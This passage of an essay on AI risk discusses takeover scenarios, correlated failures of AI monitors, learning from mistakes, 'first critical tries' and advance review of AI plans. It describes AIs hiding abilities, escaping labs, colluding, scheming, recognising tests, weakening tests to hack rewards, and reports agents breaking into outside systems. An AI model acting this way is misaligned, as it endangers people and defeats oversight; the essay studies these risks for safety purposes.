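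The defender also has to guess which attack to prepare for. Wohlstetter complained that Western planners imagined Soviet bombers flying over the Arctic, straight through the American warning line, perhaps after days of visible preparation. He called such assumptions "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". The Nobel-winning physicist Patrick Blackett wrote in 1956 that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility that a secret invention would change the whole military situation. A few pages later he called it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Within two years it was widely known that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads. A country can estimate how many of its launchers would survive only for the kinds of attack it has thought of, so the estimate is least reliable against an opponent that is better at thinking of attacks.

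### An AI that attacks the ability to respond

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that hides its abilities while it prepares and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. It might then launch a strike that eliminates human beings and any automatic systems that could oppose it. Like Israel's attack in 1967, the strike would target the other side's ability to respond, but it would do so everywhere and permanently. If it succeeded, nobody would be left to act on an understanding of what had happened.

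An AI might be more intelligent than its opponents and still be unable to do this. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the longer scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gets access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus points out that each step gives people a chance to stop Sable. AI companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could tighten security. Inventing the factories might take a long time even with excellent simulations, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

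In Kraus's account of the story, the plague lasts for years and nobody ever suspects an AI. This makes the story a weaker example of a lost ability to respond than it first appears. For much of the plague there are still people, governments and working computers, but nobody has the right explanation. Someone who worked it out in the first year might still have been able to do something. Kraus finds it implausible that nobody would work it out in a world already used to capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a cleverer AI than their fictional one would act faster. That is possible, but they would then have to show that the faster plan would work.

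Other AI systems might also resist. Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that many would have reasons to stop any single agent from taking control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus replies that the agents' loyalty might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. OpenAI's agents in 2026 give some support to both sides. They cooperated through their message board, but they were all doing the same kind of test, and nobody had assigned any of them to guard against the others.

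Nuclear deterrence offers little help here. Wohlstetter says that a deterrent strategy is aimed at a rational enemy and that deterrence is a matter of comparing risks. An AI might be rational in this sense and still have little to lose, for instance if it has copies on many machines or doesn't mind being switched off once its task is done. People who want to respond to such an AI should probably plan to stop it and recover rather than rely on its fear of punishment.

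### Resilience and slow adoption

The fullest case that people would keep the ability to respond is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They recommend resilience, by which they mean acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. The aim is to make harm from a shock both less likely and less severe.

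Their example of a shock is a sudden release or theft of a powerful model. A country that had already secured its hospitals' computers and could screen orders for dangerous biological material would suffer less from either. Similarly, Michael Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that whether a molecule could start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Preparation may let a population survive an action that would otherwise be decisive.

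Many of these measures work without anyone understanding the attacker's plan. An email filter and a well-designed browser can protect an employee from a phishing message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and misaligned AI should be of this kind, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Such defences are useful against a more capable opponent, whose reasoning the defenders may not be able to follow. But a filter works only against attacks that pass through it, and defenders still have to decide where to put the filters.

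The essay's argument also depends on slow adoption. A system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory. When the essay was written, its authors had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they said the adoption rate should continue to be tracked. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay and a book project, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If he is right, most of what people would need in order to respond will remain under human control for a long time.

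Slow adoption protects people mainly from systems they choose to adopt. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and the agency that runs Medicare, neither of which had put them in charge of anything. An agent that can do this can reach equipment whose owners have never bought an AI product, and only the defences can then protect it. Seeing robots fail early tests is also less reassuring if a system can behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and during deployment, with AI helping to detect it.

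The essay excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves out the field in which people have worked hardest to destroy their opponents' ability to respond. A government could accept everything in the essay about banks and hospitals and still be unsure whether its army could function after a surprise attack by AI systems.

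In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for more diffuse risks as well as potentially catastrophic ones. They describe AI as a more serious challenge because institutions must react to effects that nobody can foresee. Their argument now relies less on prediction, which makes it harder to refute with a single wrong forecast. In *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing a year after the original essay suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The critic may be right, but the essay's popularity has no bearing on whether hospitals could recover from an attack.

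### Defences that fail together

The launcher calculation applies to these defences too. Suppose a company uses ten AI monitors to look for dangerous behaviour, and each one misses 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss an attack is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all the monitors are built on the same model, there may be attacks that none of them can see. Let *c* be the chance that an attack exploits such a shared weakness. With *n* monitors that each miss a share *q* of all other attacks, the chance that every monitor misses is:

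*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If *c* is 5% and *q* is 20%, one monitor misses 24% of attacks, two miss about 9%, and five miss just over 5%, after which adding monitors makes almost no difference. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *c* for real systems, but even a small shared weakness soon matters more than the number of monitors.

The attack that defeated the Go program KataGo also worked against Leela Zero and other programs, although different people had developed them. Programs trained in similar ways can apparently share a blind spot without sharing any code. Buying monitors from three companies is still probably better than buying three from one, but it may not give three independent chances of noticing an attack.

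Narayanan and Kapoor cite this danger in arguing against restricting powerful AI to a few companies. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather promote competition and open models, which people can run and modify themselves. Hugging Face's investigators relied on an open model in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading powerful models more widely might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend this policy cautiously and are ready to change course.

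Giving monitors access to other systems can create another shared weakness. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously review the memories, outputs and emails of more advanced systems. Such monitors would be useful, but an attacker who took control of them could read the same material. Schelling noticed the same problem with satellites, which might warn a country of an attack and later help its enemy choose targets. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the principle of least privilege, a standard rule of computer security that gives each program only the access it needs. A monitor that can raise an alarm but cannot change the system it watches would at least be less useful to an attacker.

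The surest way to avoid a shared weakness is to keep some responses that don't use AI. A hospital could keep printed drug charts, and an electricity company could keep staff who know how to restart a power station by hand. These methods are slow and would handle far fewer patients or customers, so they look wasteful in a normal year. As with the pensions office, a regular drill would show whether they still work. Managers can switch off a different shared component each time, such as the AI service, the network or the login system. If switching off the login system also locks the cupboard with the printed charts, the backup depends on the same component as the system it is meant to replace, as with the 100 launchers on one command link.

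## Whether there will be another attempt to learn from

Egypt was able to use the lesson of its 1967 defeat in another war, but not every loser gets another attempt. How many attempts someone gets depends partly on what they are attempting. A baker can try again after a bad loaf, but probably not after the bakery goes bankrupt.

### When no single decision matters much

Learning from mistakes works best in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little harm. Suppose an AI system sorts a company's post. It misfiles some letters, the staff find them, and the developers retrain the system on the corrected examples. Nobody has to predict every unusual kind of letter, because the system can learn about each kind after it starts to arrive.

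To make this exact, suppose the system makes *T* decisions in a row. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the total value we can expect if it chooses output *y* at step *t* and behaves well from then on. Let *ρ* be the most that any one choice can change this value, and let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what it has done. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves well throughout, within some constant multiple of:

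*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If *ρ*, *k* and the constant are all 1, the system loses at most 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 each, and at most 1,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.001 each. If retraining takes ten times as long, the limit is ten times as high.

Retraining can achieve this because the total loss splits into one part for each decision. *U*ₜ assumes good behaviour after step *t*, so the part for that step is the gap between the output a well-behaved system would have chosen and the one this system chose. Keeping the sum of these gaps small is a standard problem in online learning, the study of programs that learn while they work. Mathematicians have proved that training by small corrections solves it when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks don't meet that condition,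 so for them the argument relies on experience instead of proof.

A low-stakes setting leaves out the cases that worry people most, where a single decision matters a great deal because it does lasting damage, as Viking 1's battery update did, or because it lets an AI seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrains it. The setting also gives people time to correct mistakes but doesn't make mistakes easier to notice, so the company could still slowly lose track of its records through thousands of misfiled letters.

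### When the risks multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is therefore the product of the payoffs.

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Its average payoff is 0.999 throughout, so it would be excellent by a standard based only on averages. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, it would have to keep its risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round.

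The agent can't find out how risky its actions are by watching what happens, because it sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely one was. But it can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the present situation. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor would do in situation *x′*, its payoff changes by at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*.

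The goal is for the agent to do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The first theorem is that no method can guarantee this in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks so rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

A version of their proof with small numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated kinds of situation, all equally common. Each offers one action that is always safe and one that causes a catastrophe 1 time in 40,000 on average. The agent has a million rounds and asks the mentor 1,000 times, so it learns the safe action for at most 1,000 kinds of situation. It has to guess in the other 900,000 or so rounds, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the agent has no way to find out that it was wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over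 all the rounds is roughly *e*^(−450,000/40,000), or about 1 in 77,000.

### How a mentor can help

The agent can avoid this result if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of the set of rules the mentor might be following. This is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers matches some rule in the set. The rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than *d* metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of *d* makes a driver brake at 20 metres but not at 10. In the proof, the mentor's answer in one kind of situation gives no information about the answer in any other, so the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of kinds increases.

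Plaut and colleagues give a method that works when the set of possible rules has finite VC dimension and the situations are random enough not to be concentrated on a few hard cases. It also works when an opponent chooses the situations, if the rules have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The agent keeps a list of possible rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever its situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor is known to have chosen the action it is about to take. As the number of rounds grows, both its expected shortfall against the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

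This can take a very long time. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the guaranteed limit on questions over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For a million rounds, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the limit is about 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and 720,000 when *n* is 10. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out someone having to answer that many.

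*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that is never reset and whose actions change the situations it faces later. This agent has to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can learn which is which only by trying one. Some earlier work avoided the problem by judging an agent only on how well it did from its current position, but by that standard an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

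The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. Under similar assumptions about what is learnable, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent still asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. An agent in Hell loses reward in every later round, so an agent can meet this standard only if it very rarely goes there.

Both papers depend on a mentor who already knows how to avoid the irreparable mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent. Advanced AI presents this difficulty because no one has experience controlling a system that could take over the world.

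### The first critical try

Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) quotes a 2022 passage in which Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, when they first run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but says they could not learn from a large enough mistake with the stronger one. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas about alignment were any good.

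In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the low-stakes setting, agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be a critical try that people have to get right. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it, and accuses Yudkowsky of often confusing the two claims. He says that solving a scientific problem without such feedback would be incredibly hard, but he expects to have a lot of it.

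Carlsmith argues that calling something a critical try doesn't make it dangerous. When you drink from a new bottle of water, you rely on it not to contain a deadly poison, and if you are wrong you won't learn from your mistake. This is rarely a reason not to drink. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions, as they did for the Moon landing. On this view, pessimists need to show that practice with weaker AIs can't teach people enough.

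He adds that a critical try may succeed without anyone having solved the problem. Suppose developers are about to release an AI and can't tell whether it is scheming (pretending to be aligned so that it can gain power later). AIs trained this way may simply not scheme. The developers would then be safe whatever they did, although they would have taken a terrible risk given what they knew.

### Four ways to hold a decisive advantage

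Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, and whether there has to be a critical try at all depends partly on which type AIs might gain. With a unilateral or coordination advantage, an attempt to take over succeeds by definition, so any correction has to come before the AIs try. With the two correlation types, the AIs act separately, and people may be able to deal with some of them before the others begin.

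| Type of advantage | What the AIs could do | Time for correction once the first AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | None |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over by working together, and are able to do so | None once they all act together |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs could disempower humanity by seeking power separately within a short period | Little |
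| Long-term correlation | Several AIs could do the same over a long period | More, perhaps months between one AI and the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI can ever take over the world. But they may need other powerful AIs to keep each one in check, and those AIs could join forces. People could try to prevent them from communicating privately, but the AIs could still act separately at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a reason to seek power in the same week. One AI's visible attempt might also persuade others that this was their best chance.

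Time helps most with the long-term type. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself, and another does the same in a different country. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have fully recovered by then, but if it comes within a few days, they have to deal with both at once.

An AI's chance of a successful takeover would probably rise gradually from one system to the next, so the critical try may have no clear beginning. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also suggests that people could lose control before any AI had a good chance of taking over, if each increase in AI capability left less room for meaningful human decisions.

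### Two failures after careful preparation

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that what people learn from weaker systems may not be enough, and denies having claimed that they can learn nothing from them. Besides Viking 1, his main examples are a lost space probe and the defeat of France in 1940.

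NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. It flew for 330 days and lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that vapours from the fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted.

NASA had learned from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. But no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky says the preparation helped, since a less careful team would have lost the probe much sooner, but the mission still failed.

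However, NASA got another attempt. In 1996 it launched the Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments and studied Mars from orbit for about nine years. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss was final only for the project and the people who had staked part of their careers on it. The example shows that careful people can fail on a first attempt, but not how often they do.

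In his account of 1940, France had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts. France expected the forested Ardennes to slow the Germans enough for French troops to get there first, but the Germans crossed quickly and France fell. He imagines an official in 1929 objecting that France will get thousands of chances to fight German soldiers. This is true but misses the point, because France might not get another chance after losing the war. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but can usually run out of money only once.

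Some of this history needs correcting. The strongest forts of the Maginot Line faced Germany, and the defences along the Belgian border were much lighter. One reader, who doesn't claim to be a military historian but draws on the historian Bret Devereaux, replies that the Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. On this view, the Line did its job and the army lost the battle. Historians generally agree about the Line's purpose, but the reader's claim that France wanted to settle the war in one great battle is more doubtful. French and British leaders mostly planned for a long war in which their larger resources would wear Germany down.

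The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through Belgium. In March 1940 he changed his plan so that his best reserve army would hurry to the Netherlands. The Germans attacked on 10 May and crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, on the far side of the Ardennes, three days later. Winston Churchill recalled that he asked Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, and that Gamelin answered that there was none.

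So France's worst mistake was probably sending its reserve abroad, not the fortifications it had spent eleven years building. As late as the week of the attack, Gamelin could have decided to keep the reserve in France, and with it he might have survived being surprised. Yudkowsky is right that France could not fight the campaign again, but other countries could use the lesson. Britain was still fighting, and the United States set up a separate armoured force that July after watching the German tanks. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

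Yudkowsky also argues that experience can make people worse prepared, as it did the French generals, who had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from the last war. This is a fair warning to AI developers whose earlier systems have behaved well. But Germany's generals had fought in the same war and drew better conclusions from it.

### One attempt for each side

Another reader of *Irretrievability* points out that Germany, too, had only one attempt at its plan for 1940. In any war for survival, both sides get one attempt and one of them usually wins, so having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. But a side in a war can win because its opponent makes the larger mistake, and a space probe has no opponent.

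A single contest can help the weaker side. If the stronger player wins 60% of games, the weaker player has a 40% chance of winning a single game but only about a 32% chance of winning a best-of-five match, because luck matters less in a longer match.

An AI might get only one attempt to take over, because people who caught it could shut it down and watch its successors more closely. But some readers of the essay doubt that one failure would stop it. If an AI released a disease that spread poorly, and nobody traced it to the AI, it could try something else. An AI that had copied itself to other computers might survive even if people did find out. And an AI far more capable than people could easily succeed on its first attempt, as an adult would in a game of chess against a baby.

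People have to stop every attempt because the AIs need only one to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of working, that falls to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much understanding failed attempts could reduce the risk.

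One reader worries that a series of clumsy failures would teach later AIs what to avoid while persuading people that misaligned AIs are not very dangerous. In his example, developers treat an early escape as an ordinary security problem and fix the security without changing the AI's motives.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

Most of Yudkowsky's better-informed critics accept that there will be a critical try but disagree with him about how much people can learn before it. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's 2022 argument, replied to the new essay that every level of AI capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He expects work with weaker AIs to reduce that risk substantially at the next level. How much it helps will depend on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems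 are to the stronger ones.

Analogies can't settle this question. A great deal of relevant experience was too little for the Mars Observer but enough for the Moon landing, and we can't infer from either case how closely a future AI will resemble the ones developers can study now.

Yudkowsky's strongest reason for pessimism is that people can safely experiment only on AIs that are unable to kill them, and an AI that reasons well will know whether it is able to. You can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, even if they haven't changed, because they can see that the billion is worth stealing. Ordinary engineering rarely has this problem, since a valve doesn't behave better because someone is testing it.

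Small steps help only if an earlier step would reveal the danger of a later one. One reader writes that if you feared a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb with a tenth of its yield and then one with a fifth wouldn't help. Another replies that forecasters can usually learn something from similar past cases, so anyone who claims that the next step will be completely different should have to argue for it. Both points are reasonable, since a smaller explosion might be useful if physicists could measure how close it came to igniting the air, but not if they could only see that it hadn't.

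Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that the chance to prevent a takeover could end years before one happens, thinks some attempts are more of a first try than others. The eleventh flight of a spacecraft that has carried astronauts safely ten times is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts, but the first flight of any craft above the atmosphere is much closer to one. He expects several critical tries with AI, because each generation of systems may help build the next.

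He would guess a two-thirds chance of success with one critical try and the usual amount of human overoptimism. Two independent tries with those odds would have a 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 chance of at least one failure, or about 56%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because if the same alignment method worked for every generation, succeeding on the first try would make later successes more likely. He puts the chance of failure under companies' present plans at 80% or 90%, mainly because they are racing one another and understand their systems poorly.

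Kokotajlo also suggests ways to make such a try less critical or less of a first. Monitoring and layers of protection could keep a misaligned AI from doing irreparable damage. Realistic tests could give people experience with very similar situations, if the AI couldn't tell they were tests.

### Where to direct the effort

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this works for AI alignment, we probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in the cases where it fails, and he concludes that people who want to reduce the danger should generally concentrate on those.

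In *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), Beren Millidge replies that what people do now affects which of these cases occurs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that trial and error will work, and that people survive 95% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The risk of disaster is 4% from the first case and 14% from the second, or 18% in total. More than three-quarters of that risk comes from the case where trial and error fails, which is where Wentworth says most of the danger lies.

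If researchers raised the chance of survival in that case from 30% to 50%, the total risk would fall to 14%. If they instead raised the chance that trial and error works from 80% to 90%, it would fall to 11.5%. The second option is better with these numbers, but other numbers would favour the first. Wentworth's argument shows where most of the danger is, but people also need to know how much each kind of work would reduce the risk.

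Millidge also doubts that anyone can solve the problem by reasoning alone, because errors accumulate in long arguments that nobody checks against the world. An argument with 20 independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being right overall. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to get alignment right without practice, but it doesn't show that the available practice will be good enough.

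*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a middle course in which developers begin with an AI that is more or less under control and fairly corrigible (willing to let people correct it) in familiar conditions, then carefully improve it until it is fully corrigible. Its writer, who proposed the CAST approach to building corrigible AI, still thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. This middle course also requires the first AI to accept corrections well enough, and for long enough, for developers to make the later ones.

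### Measuring what carries over

Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the replies by Marks and Kokotajlo measure how well fixes developed on weaker models work on stronger ones. Researchers could measure this by developing a fix on an older model and then trying it, unchanged, on a newer one they had not used during development. They should write down beforehand how well they expect it to work, because otherwise they could easily explain any result afterwards.

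Suppose the newer model misbehaves in 20% of tests without a fix, in 8% with the old fix and in 4% with the best fix researchers can develop on the newer model itself. The old fix then provides (20 − 8)/(20 − 4) = 75% of the available benefit. Researchers could repeat this comparison across several generations of models. A slow decline in the old fix's share of the benefit would support Marks, while a sudden collapse whenever models gained some new ability, such as telling tests from real use, would support Yudkowsky.

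The comparison with the newer model's own best fix matters because a fix that does poorly on a stronger model may never have worked well. Fixes can fail even when the models have not improved. OpenAI's agents, for example, soon replaced the message board that the company had erased.

Even a model that passes every test could still pose a lot of risk. If it passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. If each failure in real use were catastrophic, a system with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a catastrophe. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use closely.

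No experiment can safely include the last step, in which an AI has the power to take over. Researchers can try to make a harmless test look like that situation, but a capable AI may recognize the test. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It might reveal a scheming AI before it acts, while developers could still correct the mistake. Another reader replies that the company would carry on anyway for fear that a competitor would catch up.

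## When and how to judge an action before it is taken

When a mistake could leave no chance to recover, people have to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. This takes time and money, and a careful reviewer will turn down some good plans along with the bad ones. Whether a review is worth doing depends on how much reviewers can learn from it and how much harm a mistake would do.

### What waiting is worth

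Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a government that must decide whether to let a developer build on wilderness. If the government preserves the land and later learns that few people care about it, the developer can still build. But once he builds, nobody can restore the wilderness, even if the government later learns that people valued it highly. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which economists miss if they ignore the chance of learning more. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year.

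The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has this value only if people may learn something that would change their minds. A committee that postpones a plan for a year and then votes on the same evidence gains none of this value.

Suppose an AI proposes a plan that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 otherwise. The people in charge have several choices.

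| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Refuse | | 0 |
| Pay 2 for a perfect review, then act only if the plan is good | 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 7 |
| Pay 2 for a review that catches half the bad plans | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 − 2 | −3 |
| Act now, if a bad outcome can be reversed for a total loss of 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Without a review, they should refuse the plan, even though it works nine times out of ten. A perfect review raises the plan's value to 7. A review that catches only half the bad plans is worse than refusing every plan, because people go ahead with the other half. With these figures, a review has to catch at least 65% of bad plans to be better than refusing every plan.

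If people can easily reverse a bad outcome, acting first is better than even a perfect review, because every action would need the review but only those that go wrong need repair. This depends on the repair nearly always working. If people understand the problem too late in more than about 8% of bad cases, and lose the full 200 in each of those, the perfect review is better.

Waiting can be right even when acting now looks profitable. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 200, acting now would be worth 4, but the perfect review would still make the plan worth 7.

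Waiting can also do irreversible damage. A patient may die while a doctor waits a week for a test result. The OECD points out that money can also be hard to recover, for instance when someone has spent it on a fishing fleet that has no other use. A reviewer who treats refusal as the safe choice has to check that the opportunity will still be there later.

The table also leaves out the possibility of trying part of a plan. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can build a little instead of all or nothing. Suppose people can carry out a tenth of the AI's plan and see from the result whether the rest is good. A good plan still gains 10 in the end, and a bad one loses 20, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, the same as with the perfect review. But a small trial won't reveal a danger that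 appears only at full scale, or an agent that behaves well only while little is at stake.

### Checking a plan that you could not have devised

The 65% threshold is a problem if the AI is much more capable than its reviewers. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no AI plan could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. He had in mind a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he says he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI.

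His argument starts from the fact that people can't carry out such an act today. An AI that can must know something they don't, at the very least that a certain series of actions would have the desired result. People who lack this knowledge can't work out all the consequences of the plan. If they could, he says, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He adds that you couldn't reliably check the plans of someone as clever as you who was trying to fool you, and a cleverer AI's plans would be even harder to check. In the worst case the plan is strongly uncontainable, so even seeing the full design would not help reviewers.

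In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk, and people could judge these contributions one at a time.

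Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree about the size of the plan as well as how hard it is to check. Even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody can check a plan to destroy every GPU in the world, Christiano could still be right that people can check the next hundred research papers. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the premise that smaller contributions would not be enough.

Asked for examples of work that is easy to check, Christiano named computer-science papers, software, theories in physics and computer chips. In some cases, people can test the finished product. Running experiments on a quantum computer, for example, is much easier than building one. Christiano thinks it is almost certainly also easier to judge a design on paper than to produce it, but says he has less experience with that. If people can take an action only once, they have to judge it from the design, so his best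 examples provide the least evidence about the cases where advance review matters most.

Even on paper, checking is sometimes very easy. A computer can check the prime factors of a large number almost instantly by multiplying them, while finding those factors could take impractically long. But in 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Kempe's mistake was accidental, whereas an AI trying to deceive reviewers could put a flaw where they seldom look. A reviewer who finds 95% of accidental flaws might therefore find far fewer than 65% of deliberate ones.

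Christiano answers that someone else could look for the flaw and explain it, and that judging the explanation would be easier than inventing the deceptive design. This could help a great deal, but only if the critic can find the flaw and is willing to report it. Reviewers may also not know which questions to ask. Someone who pays a contractor for software can see whether it runs, but might never think to ask whether a stranger could break into it.

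*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats this dispute as the main difference between its writer's views and Christiano's. If the writer assumed that solutions were generally easy to check, most of his other opinions about AI would be close to Christiano's. He describes this as his best guess about what Christiano thinks.

People can usually check a plan if they have a clear test for success that nobody can fake and that doesn't require carrying out the whole plan. They can check an AI's battery design this way, since a laboratory can build one and charge it a thousand times. Yudkowsky's view applies better to a plan to reform a country's currency, because its success depends on how millions of people react over many years, and nobody can test it on a copy of the country first. A new drug is somewhere in between, because trials can reveal common side effects within months but may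 miss a rare one that appears ten years later.

### Training an agent to make plans that people understand

Christiano illustrated the reviewer's dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and give up many useful things the AI could do. Developers face the same choice when they train an agent, because they can reward it for plans that look good beforehand or for results that look good afterwards.

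In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) chose the first. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a strategy its designers would not want, and at least two of the steps are useful only in combination. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

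In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises its reward for that action plus all the rewards it can expect later:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval instead:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

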